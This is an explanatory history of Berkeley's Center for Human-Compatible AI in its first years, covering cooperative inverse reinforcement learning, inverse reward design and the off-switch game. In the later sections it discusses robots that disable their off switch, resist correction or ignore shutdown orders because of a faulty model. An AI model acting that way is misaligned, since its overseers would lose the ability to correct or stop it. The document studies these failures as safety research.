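# The Center for Human-Compatible AI: its first year and its 2017 progress report

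## How the centre was founded and who worked there in its first year

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, with branches at Cornell University and the University of Michigan. It opened in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley. Its members study how to build AI systems that serve people's preferences and remain under human control even if the systems come to make better decisions than humans. In slides for a January 2017 talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), Russell wrote that the aim was to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". He calls a system provably beneficial if a mathematician could show from stated assumptions that it benefits people.

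Russell hoped to change the direction of a field whose standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, he had written with Peter Norvig. Almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries were using the book by 2020, according to *Progress Report 2020* (Russell, 2020). He objected to a practice that most AI researchers took for granted, in which a designer writes down an objective for the machine to pursue. Machines take such objectives literally, and Russell expected the results to get worse as machines grew more capable. On the January 2017 slides he went through the usual reasons for not worrying. He answered the suggestion that people could just switch off a troublesome machine with "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that". He also thought it would not help to leave self-preservation out of the machine's goals, because a robot sent for coffee would still have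 a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not then fetch the coffee.

No copy of CHAI's 2017 progress report turned up, so this account relies on other documents from the period, namely the funder's grant page, newsletters, profiles of students and the centre's own news items. Russell and his staff reviewed the centre's first four years in their September 2020 report, but by then they had three more years of results than in 2017. CHAI (2022) reused passages from that report, and Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, covered only the year to May 2023.

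### Four terms

Value alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves actually want. The trouble starts with how engineers state a goal. In much of AI, they write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and the system searches for the behaviour that maximises the total over time. Anything the designer leaves out of the rule has no effect on that total. At the launch, Russell gave the example of a household robot told to clean the bath. If its reward function has a term for the bath but none for clothes, scrubbing with somebody's white dress doesn't reduce its total reward.

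Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a person's behaviour to work out which reward function they are pursuing, whereas the usual method starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. A robot that watches people reluctantly get out of bed and put up with a noisy machine to get a caffè latte has evidence of how much they value coffee at that hour. This evidence is imperfect because, as Russell conceded from the start, people differ widely in their values and often fail to live up to them. A learner that treats every action as a considered choice will therefore draw wrong conclusions.

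Corrigibility, the last of the four, means that a system lets the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. The idea is older than CHAI. Russell credited the definition of its opposite, incorrigibility, to Nate Soares and colleagues. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent safety research group in Berkeley. Corrigibility matters most when alignment has failed, because operators can shut down a corrigible machine that has the wrong goal and try again.

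### The launch and the money

Berkeley announced the centre on 29 August 2016. Most of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, which recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Spread evenly, that is about $1.1 million a year, less than Russell thought the centre could use. He estimated that a fully funded centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and would later need roughly $7 million a year.

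Russell already had other funders. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had given about $340,000. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, had given about $280,000, and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, had promised about $1.5 million over ten years. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, listed the first two as funders of the centre. According to Open Philanthropy, however, all three grants supported Russell's own research and his students, and he had already committed most of the money or soon would. The grants therefore left little for a new centre to spend, and Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce one without substantial new funds.

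Russell also had an application pending with the National Science Foundation for an "Expedition" grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Final proposals were due in January 2017, and a decision would take some months more. Open Philanthropy knew that competition for these grants was stiff and set the size of its own grant without waiting for the decision. CHAI does not seem to have received a federal grant on that scale, since in 2020 Russell described gifts from organisations and individuals as its primary support.

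Russell meant to spend the money on researchers. In a statement Conn published two days after the launch, he said the work was at a very early stage and that he hoped to find "some excellent PhD students and postdocs" and begin training them.

### Faculty at three universities

Seven professors joined Russell as co-investigators and collaborators. The posts listed below are the ones Open Philanthropy gave in 2016, and the fields come mostly from the biographies in CHAI's *Our People*.

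| Name | University and post in 2016 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley, associate professor of computer science | Robot learning, including learning from human demonstrations |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley, assistant professor of computer science | Human-robot interaction |
| Tom Griffiths | Berkeley, professor of psychology and cognitive science | Mathematical models of human thinking |
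| Bart Selman | Cornell, professor of computer science | Automated reasoning and planning |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell, professor of computer science | Reasoning about knowledge, belief and uncertainty |
| Michael Wellman | Michigan, professor of computer science | Game theory and computational markets |
| Satinder Singh Baveja | Michigan, professor of computer science | Reinforcement learning |

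Griffiths is the only member of the group from outside computer science. The plan to learn values by observation calls for psychology, because inferring a person's goals from their behaviour requires a theory of how people act on their goals, including the mistakes they make. Russell said at the launch that he expected to add economists, philosophers and other social scientists. Abbeel also worked as a research scientist at the AI company OpenAI in 2016 and 2017.

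It is hard to establish what the four professors at Cornell and Michigan did for CHAI in its first year. Russell went through the centre's main outputs one by one in 2020, but the list explicitly left out both satellite groups. Selman represented the centre in public at least once. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) listed him and Russell under CHAI's name on a panel about superintelligence at a conference at Asilomar, California, alongside Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others.

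The other evidence is the bibliography at the back of the 2020 report. For 2016 and 2017 it lists ten items by Halpern, alone or with co-authors. One is his book *Actual Causality*, which came out in 2016, too early to owe much to a centre that opened that August. Others are closer to CHAI's concerns, such as a 2017 paper on causality, responsibility and blame in team plans. Singh Baveja has one entry for those years, "Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning", a 2017 paper with Kareem Amin and Nan Jiang that falls squarely within the centre's programme. Selman and Wellman have none. The bibliography doesn't show whether CHAI's money or meetings contributed to any of these papers. Judging by the surviving record, the centre was mostly a Berkeley group in its first year.

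### The students

Much of that group was in place before the centre launched. Russell and Dragan had taught a graduate course called "Human-Compatible AI" some months earlier, in the spring of 2016, and Russell later credited the centre's courses with drawing in several students, including Smitha Milli and Jaime Fernández Fisac. After the launch, CHAI held weekly research meetings for graduate students, and its *Spotlights* profiled some of the attendees.

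Dylan Hadfield-Menell did the most to set the direction of the early research. He had started his doctorate in 2013, after a master's degree at MIT, and Russell, Dragan and Abbeel supervised him jointly. He was first author of the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which treats teaching values as a game that a human and a robot play as partners, and of a second paper on whether a robot will let a person switch it off. He began working on these subjects at Berkeley.

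Milli was still an undergraduate for most of the centre's first year. She worked with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell on how obedient a robot should be, since people sometimes give orders that go against their own preferences. The four posted their paper in May 2017. Milli interned at OpenAI that summer and then stayed at Berkeley for a doctorate.

Daniel Filan, a student of Russell's, worked on machines that can rewrite their own code. Such a machine might replace its goal with an easier one that people may not like. In a 2016 paper with Tom Everitt, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter, he found that an agent leaves its goals alone if and only if it foresees what the change would lead to and judges that future by its current goals. Filan then turned to economics. He suspected that solutions to the problem of writing a contract that gets someone to act in an employer's interest might also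 apply to AI.

Fisac, a doctoral student in control and robotics, worked on the CIRL game. Earlier solutions assumed that the human and robot were perfectly rational and could agree on a plan in advance, which real people and robots cannot count on. According to CHAI's summary, he and his colleagues instead modelled a "pedagogic" human, who acts partly in order to teach, and a "pragmatic" robot, which interprets each action as that of an imperfect teacher. The resulting robots were better collaborators, and the paper took second place for a "Blue Sky Ideas" award at a 2017 robotics symposium.

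Vael Gates, a neuroscience student with Griffiths, helped with that paper and also studied what a machine should do when it serves several people who want different things, a question the paper leaves out. Gates and colleagues gave volunteers a problem that required them to mediate between several parties' preferences, then tried to fit a quantitative model to the answers. They hoped to find a baseline for what people consider fair that later researchers could compare an AI system's behaviour with.

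More researchers joined CHAI in 2017. Karthika Mohan came as a postdoctoral scholar from the University of California, Los Angeles, where she had worked on causal inference with Judea Pearl. Adam Gleave began a doctorate. Rohin Shah, who had spent three years working on programming languages at Berkeley, switched to AI safety and joined that autumn. Russell got the recruits he had hoped for, though Shah, at least, arrived too late to have worked on the first year's papers.

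### Staff, interns and the first workshop

Apart from papers, CHAI's first contribution to the wider field was a reading list, the "Annotated bibliography of recommended materials". *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, compiled by Issa Rice on the Timelines wiki, dates it to around December 2016. Rice's chronology is the only source for this date.

Mark Nitzberg seems to have become executive director soon afterwards. The Org's *Mark Nitzberg*, an entry on a site of professional profiles, lists him in the post from February 2017. CHAI's own biography of him gives no starting date, but SCAI's *Mark Nitzberg* (2025), a conference biography, calls him the founding executive director, which is consistent with that date. Nitzberg had a Harvard doctorate in computer vision and had made his career in business. He had founded a company that made aids for people with poor sight, and after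 Amazon's subsidiary A9 bought it, he ran computer vision products at A9.

Andrew Critch came from MIRI, where he was a research fellow. MIRI's March 2017 newsletter reported that he had begun a two-year stint at CHAI to help launch its research programme (MIRI, 2017). That December, the Future of Life Institute's *EVA Participant Bios* (2017) still listed him as a MIRI research fellow, as well as a visiting postdoc at Berkeley. While on leave from MIRI, he also helped to start the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that supplied CHAI with staff and services from outside the university.

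The centre held its first annual workshop on 5 and 6 May 2017. About 30 people attended, including professors, graduate students and other researchers with a strong interest in reducing existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The organisers selected the participants, and in later years they relied on recommendations from past participants. The workshop grew to 50 people in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when it took place online. Russell wrote that a little over half of the 2020 participants reported significant changes to their own work as a result. He gave no such figure for 2017.

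Russell and Dragan also addressed the public during the year. In November 2016 Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe published "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence" in *MIT Technology Review*, and in May 2017 the centre posted news of Russell's TED talk on three principles for safer AI. Dragan announced that she would lead a summer programme at Berkeley to introduce high-school students to human-centred AI. Some of the exact dates are doubtful. An item in CHAI's *News* about a Montreal forum held in November 2017 is dated 11 March 2017, probably because someone swapped the day and the month.

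In October 2017 Rosie Campbell left the BBC's research and development department to become CHAI's assistant director. CHAI's first interns date from the same period, but little information about them survives. In an undated notice, CHAI congratulated a "2017/2018 intern cohort" without giving its size. The notice names one intern, Matthew Rahtz, who said he was leaving with "a very different view on what kind of research is valuable". He later wrote a workshop paper with Dragan and Hadfield-Menell. In December, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and their supervisors presented "Inverse Reward Design" at the field's main machine learning conference, in Long Beach. The paper starts from a problem also raised in CHAI (2017), that it is hard to write a reward function that captures what the designer wants.

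Critch became CHAI's first research scientist in March 2018, after the period a 2017 report could have covered. Until then, professors with other duties, their students, and postdocs on fixed terms did the centre's research.

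## Why CHAI wanted machines that are unsure of their goals

CHAI's early research grew out of Russell's objection to fixed objectives. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, his January 2017 slides, Russell pointed out that people in AI, economics, statistics, operations research and control theory all study how to reach an objective and assume that somebody else has supplied the right one. He expected a wrong objective to do more damage as AI improved, because future systems would use more information than humans and look further ahead.

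In his TED talk that April, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), Russell compared a designer who gets the objective wrong to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and starved because his food turned to gold too. A capable machine with a slightly wrong goal would also have reason to resist correction, like the robot sent for coffee, and to acquire more resources, which would help it achieve almost any goal. Russell did not think that writing objectives more carefully would solve the problem, and he later argued that specifying them completely and correctly is so difficult that the usual approach will become untenable in real-world use. In the abstract of a March 2017 talk at Stanford, also called *Provably beneficial AI* (2017), he proposed giving systems "explicit uncertainty" about what the people they help really want.

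### Three principles

Russell put the proposal in much the same three parts in January and in April:

1. The robot's only objective is to realise human values as fully as possible.
2. The robot starts out not knowing what those values are.
3. It learns about them mainly from what people do.

He told the TED audience that by values he meant "whatever it is that the human would prefer their life to be like", not a moral code. His later *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which restates the principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, refers to human "preferences" instead.

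Uncertainty about the objective changes a machine's behaviour only if the machine can learn more about the objective. If a machine is unsure which of two reward functions is right and has no way to find out, the best it can do is maximise the average of the two, so it behaves exactly like a machine with a fixed objective. Russell gave this on his slides as a reason researchers had largely ignored the subject, although AI had dealt with other kinds of uncertainty since the early 1980s. A machine that can learn more, for instance by watching people, has a reason to ask questions before acting, and Russell argued that it also has a reason to let people switch it off.

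The same idea changes how a machine should treat rewards. A system trained in the usual way to collect a reward signal may do best by seizing control of whatever produces the signal. Russell reasoned that if the signal is only a person's way of telling the machine about the true reward, the machine gains nothing by tampering with it and loses useful information.

The third principle has to account for the human failings that Russell acknowledged at the launch. The Go champion Lee Sedol played moves that lost him a game he wanted to win, so Russell thought machines would need a model of human thinking and its limits. He thought weighing many people's preferences against each other would be even harder. One of his examples was a household robot that refuses to cook for its hungry owner and leaves, because people in South Sudan need it more.

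### The research agenda

The grant page that Open Philanthropy published in 2016 listed four topics the centre might work on. The early papers covered them unevenly:

- **Learning values, for example by IRL from text and video.** The papers on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and Inverse Reward Design belong here, although the robots in them learn from actions and from written reward functions.
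- **Values that depend on terms such as "health" and "death", which are hard to observe and only partly defined.** The early papers seem to have done little on this. The closest is an experiment in Inverse Reward Design in which the robot cannot directly observe the types of terrain its designer had in mind.
- **The structure of human values, including the effects of inconsistency and limited computing power.** Fisac's paper on imperfect teachers and Milli's on obedience both deal with humans who make mistakes.
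- **Conceptual questions, such as what an ideal value system would be like, how to trade one person's interests against another's, and whether values stay stable.** Gates studied the trade-offs with volunteers, and Filan's paper on machines that rewrite their own code bears on stability.

At the launch, Russell asked for "cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions" as the measure of success. TerraSwarm (2016), a research programme that funded some of Abbeel's work, repeated the remark on its blog. In the method Russell's slides describe, a researcher defines a formal problem, assumes that the robot solves it very well, and tries to prove that the human is better off with the robot than without it. The researcher then makes the problem more realistic, step by step.

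### The CIRL game

CHAI's first formal problem of this kind appeared in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues posted that June, two months before the centre launched. The paper starts with the obvious plan, in which a robot watches a person, works out the person's reward function by IRL and adopts it. But a robot that saw its owner wanting coffee every morning would then end up wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal that the owner gets what the owner wants.

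The other fault is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person is doing the task as well as possible, as if no robot were there. But somebody who makes coffee efficiently teaches a watching robot rather little. The standard IRL framework doesn't allow for a helpful teacher, who would explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is, or a helpful learner, who would ask what the steam button does.

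CIRL makes the human and the robot two players on the same team. The formal definition of the game has eight parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the world
- A^H, the actions open to the human
- A^R, the actions open to the robot
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what this human wants
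- R, the reward function, which scores a state and a pair of actions for a given θ
- P₀, the starting distribution, which gives the odds of each initial state and θ
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Only the human observes θ. Both players know P₀, so the robot starts out knowing how likely each θ is. At every step, they both see the state, choose actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, so the designer does not have to add teaching or learning as a separate goal.

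Games whose players have different information are extremely hard to solve in general, and the standard methods take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that CIRL reduces to an easier kind of problem, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker acts without seeing everything that matters. Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players can see. At each step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that names an action for every possible θ. The human then takes the action named for her own θ. Because θ is the human's only private information, the POMDP needs only |S| × |Θ| states. The reduction also shows that, to play optimally, the players need nothing from the history beyond the current state and the robot's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each θ.

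The coordinator is a mathematical device based on the assumption that both players will follow a joint plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that nobody can program a human to do this.

### Paperclips and staples

An example from the paper shows why a human in this game should sometimes do the task slightly worse than she could. She and the robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. θ is between 0 and 1, and the robot initially treats all values as equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

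Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more than paperclips. On her own she would make two staples, which are worth 1.02, rather than one of each, which are worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, a robot that treats her as an expert demonstrator learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is then 0.25, which makes a staple worth three times as much as a paperclip, so it makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each.

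| Human makes | Worth to her | Robot makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. If she makes one of each, the total value is 51 whatever θ is. If she makes two staples, they end up with 92 staples, worth 92 × (1 − θ). She should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554, while an expert demonstrator would do so only at exactly 0.5.

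The robot has no further chance to learn after the human's turn, so it acts on its average estimate, as Russell's point about uncertainty implies. All the benefit comes from the human's choice of what to show the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach the robot, and that a robot which assumes expert behaviour models those users incorrectly.

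They also tried the idea on a larger problem, in which a simulated human steers a robot around a grid whose squares carry different rewards. The robot watches for the first half of the run, estimates the rewards with a standard IRL method, then starts from a random square and acts alone. The human acts either as an expert, who collects as much reward as possible, or as a teacher, who gives up some reward to follow a more informative path. In one of the paper's illustrations, the expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little about the other squares, while the teacher visits both high-reward areas.

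The experiment tested both kinds of human on the same 500 randomly chosen sets of reward parameters, on maps with either three or ten features. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of the parameters instead of their true values. Teaching led to lower regret than expert demonstration, and to more accurate estimates on two measures (F above 962 and p below 0.0001 in every case). The paper plots the regret values without stating them, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. In a follow-up, regret was lowest when the robot expected the human to be fairly good at the task but not perfect. A robot that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many reward functions consistent with the same path.

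The experiment had no human participants, and its simulated teacher knew how the robot learned. It therefore measured how much good teaching helps, but did not test whether real users would teach this way.

### Written rewards as evidence

People also reveal what they want when they write a reward function, even if they get it wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The paper assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in the environments she has in mind. The probability that she writes a particular reward is proportional to exp(βV), where V is how well the resulting behaviour would serve her true goals in the training environment and β measures her skill as a designer. The robot can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each reward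 she might have intended.

They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and she doesn't think to mention lava. The test maps are 5% lava, and a robot that takes her reward literally may drive through it. A robot using inverse reward design can work out that a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so her reward is no evidence about whether lava is good or bad. In the harder versions, the robot has no lava detector and sees only a list of 50 numbers for each square. The robot using inverse reward design still ran into lava less often than the literal one, though both did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that had learned only dirt, grass and target.

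Uncertainty about lava was not enough to keep the robot out of it, because a robot that maximises expected reward acts on the average of the possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made theirs plan for the worst case among the rewards it treated as plausible. This made the robot too cautious, since it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They hoped that later systems would ask the designer instead. The method also fails if the robot's list of possible rewards contains nothing close to the true one, which is a form of misspecification, an error in the assumptions from which a system learns.

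### Solving larger games

The main practical obstacle to CIRL was the amount of computation it required. The coordinator has to consider every rule it could give the human, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. For example, if a human and a robot are cooking with two ingredients, each can add either one or do nothing. With six possible recipes, the coordinator must choose among 2,187 combinations of a rule for the human and an action for the robot at every step.

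Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The human knows her own goal, so once the algorithm has fixed how the robot would respond to each of her actions, it can calculate her best action directly. That leaves only the robot's three actions to choose from. With three recipes, the new method took 0.11 seconds instead of 395, making it about 3,500 times faster. With four or more, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second.

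Some behaviour in the solutions looked odd but made sense. In a game with three ingredients and two recipes, a human who wants soup adds tomatoes, which the sandwich does not need. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing, and the robot infers this because she would have added tomatoes if she wanted soup. An IRL robot paired with a human who ignored it got the recipe wrong up to half the time. The new method also dropped the assumption that the human always chooses perfectly. In a further test, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time when the human taught, even if she was error-prone. Without teaching, success fell to about 70% with a rational human and 40% with an error-prone one. Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study that suggested people do teach in this way, but they called it very preliminary.

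Researchers now usually call such problems assistance games, a broader name that also covers work from before CHAI. Alan Fern and colleagues published a similar model in 2014, but they treated the human as part of the robot's environment, so she had no reason to teach the robot.

For years these games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. An assistant helps a player build a house in a world modelled on the video game Minecraft, without seeing the player's plan. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict the plan and the player's next moves, and a separate search algorithm to choose actions based on those predictions. With a simulated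 player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's building actions from 245 to 179.

Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others like them. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to replace reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a system to give responses that human raters prefer, but they did not compare their assistant with one trained that way. They also sketched a version for language models, in which chat messages are the actions and a description of the user's task replaces θ. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*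 (2026) develops a game of this kind for assistants that must decide when to ask the user a question. To be more realistic, its tests use an assistant whose internal model of the user differs from the simulated user it has to help.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identified a class of assistance games that a robot can solve exactly after seeing one human action. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks. The shape the person wants requires the next block to go at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. She puts it at the side. An IRL robot that initially gave her shape a 20% probability raises this to 33%, which is still too low, and builds the wrong shape. A robot that expects to be taught infers that anyone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, so it builds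 the right one. The method works only where the human loses nothing by sending such a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still consider exact solutions to assistance games in general too slow to compute while the robot is working.

Part of that difficulty is permanent. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, studied a human and an assistant who play the same game many times while the human's preferences change. They gave the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. Over time, the pair earns at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The 63% guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm,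 so it does not yet cover people who learn in their own way.

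## Whether uncertainty makes a machine accept being switched off

Before CHAI opened, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had looked in *Corrigibility* (2015) for a way to adjust a machine's goals so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) sought to give the machine a positive reason to keep the switch working. Their robot follows Russell's three principles, so it treats a person's use of the switch as evidence of what that person wants. They posted the paper in November 2016 and published it at IJCAI, a major AI conference, the next year.

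### The game and the proof

The off-switch game is a very small CIRL game. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each value it might take. The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act at once**, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the switch. This is worth U.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
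- **Defer**, by telling the human its plan and waiting. She either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the human is rational, so she lets the robot go ahead if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Deferring then yields whichever is larger, U or 0, written max(U, 0). The robot has to compare averages over its beliefs, written E[...]. Acting is worth E[U], switching off is worth 0 and deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as E[U] and at least as large as 0:

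E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So the robot never loses by deferring, because the human's decision gives it free information, which cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, it strictly gains, because the human will stop some harmful actions and allow some good ones.

The proof depends on the human's choice being connected to U. If the robot believed the switch was triggered at random, deferring would never beat the better of its other two options.

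### What happens when the human makes mistakes

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to a rational human is worth 6 on average, because she switches the robot off when the action would be worth −10.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e. She sometimes blocks the good action and sometimes allows the bad one, so deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. The limit gets tighter as the robot becomes more confident:

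| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot defers if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% of the time |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | 5% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never, if she errs at all |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the last row holds in general: a robot that is certain of the human's preferences will defer only to a perfectly rational human. They thought this was sometimes the right result, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

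They also worked out the case in which the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best option, Δ, is then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is how fast the human's probability of giving permission rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her sensitivity to U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

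A very uncertain robot is not much use, so designers should not make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also pointed out that in their game the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself.

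### How obedient a robot should be

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied orders in general, not just orders to shut down. In their model, a human gives an order in each round, and the robot either follows it or does something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights. She tends to order good actions but makes mistakes. The robot uses IRL to estimate the weights from her orders, then takes the action it estimates to be best.

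Milli and her co-authors measured the robot's obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage", the extra reward it earns on average compared with always obeying. A robot can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys. They proved that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and does better if the human is not perfectly rational. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were optimal. When the human had worse judgement, the robot learned more slowly from her orders but eventually gained more from overruling her.

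These results assume the robot has the right model of what people care about. Suppose an owner cares about speed, cost and noise, but the robot's model leaves out noise. If she asks for a slower, quieter method that costs the same, no weighting of speed and cost can justify her order, so the robot treats it as a mistake. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, but still eventually gained the full advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore advised designers to include too many features rather than too few.

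They also found that a simpler robot has two advantages over the theoretically optimal one. The simpler robot chooses the weights that make the human's orders most probable. It follows her first order if any weights could justify it, and its actions don't change if it misjudges how error-prone she is. The optimal robot, which averages over all possible weights, has neither property.

This suggested a way for a robot to detect a bad model. The simpler robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, the check helped robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others.

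### Carey's objection

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that CHAI's theorems fail when people most need an off switch. The switch is a last resort for when the designers have made a mistake, but the theorems assume that the robot's starting beliefs are correct and that its reward function is correct apart from the unknown weights. MIRI supported Carey's research.

One of Carey's examples adapts Milli's model. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The robot doesn't know that such an error is possible.

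A robot with the error takes the risky action whatever the human orders. In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which takes 2.5 off the average. She gets at most 2 in the other cases, so her average is negative whatever she does. Letting her order a shutdown makes no difference, because the faulty robot ignores the order. But if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, she can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does something else. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

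The faulty robot ignores her order to shut down because the order can change only its estimate of θ, and with the sign reversed, the risky action looks best for both values of θ. Even though the robot assumes that she makes the right choice more than 99% of the time, it can only conclude that this order is a rare mistake.

Carey built the error into the example, so it proves that a bad enough error makes the theorem's conclusion fail, but not how common such errors are. The case for taking them seriously is more general. To be safe from all such errors, a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and no computer could do the calculations. Designers will therefore have to use approximations, any of which may contain mistakes.

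Milli's check should catch the reversed sign, since no value of θ would explain the human's requests for the safe action. Carey described an error the check would miss. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot will predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial period and then take the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore orders to shut down.

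Hard-coding a robot to obey a shutdown order has problems too, because the robot may avoid situations in which the human can give the order. Carey considered rewarding the robot for shutting down, but if the reward is large, even a working robot switches itself off and achieves nothing. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise expect to receive works if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off. The reward fails if avoiding the switch brings even a small benefit, perhaps because the robot can use the switch's parts for something else.

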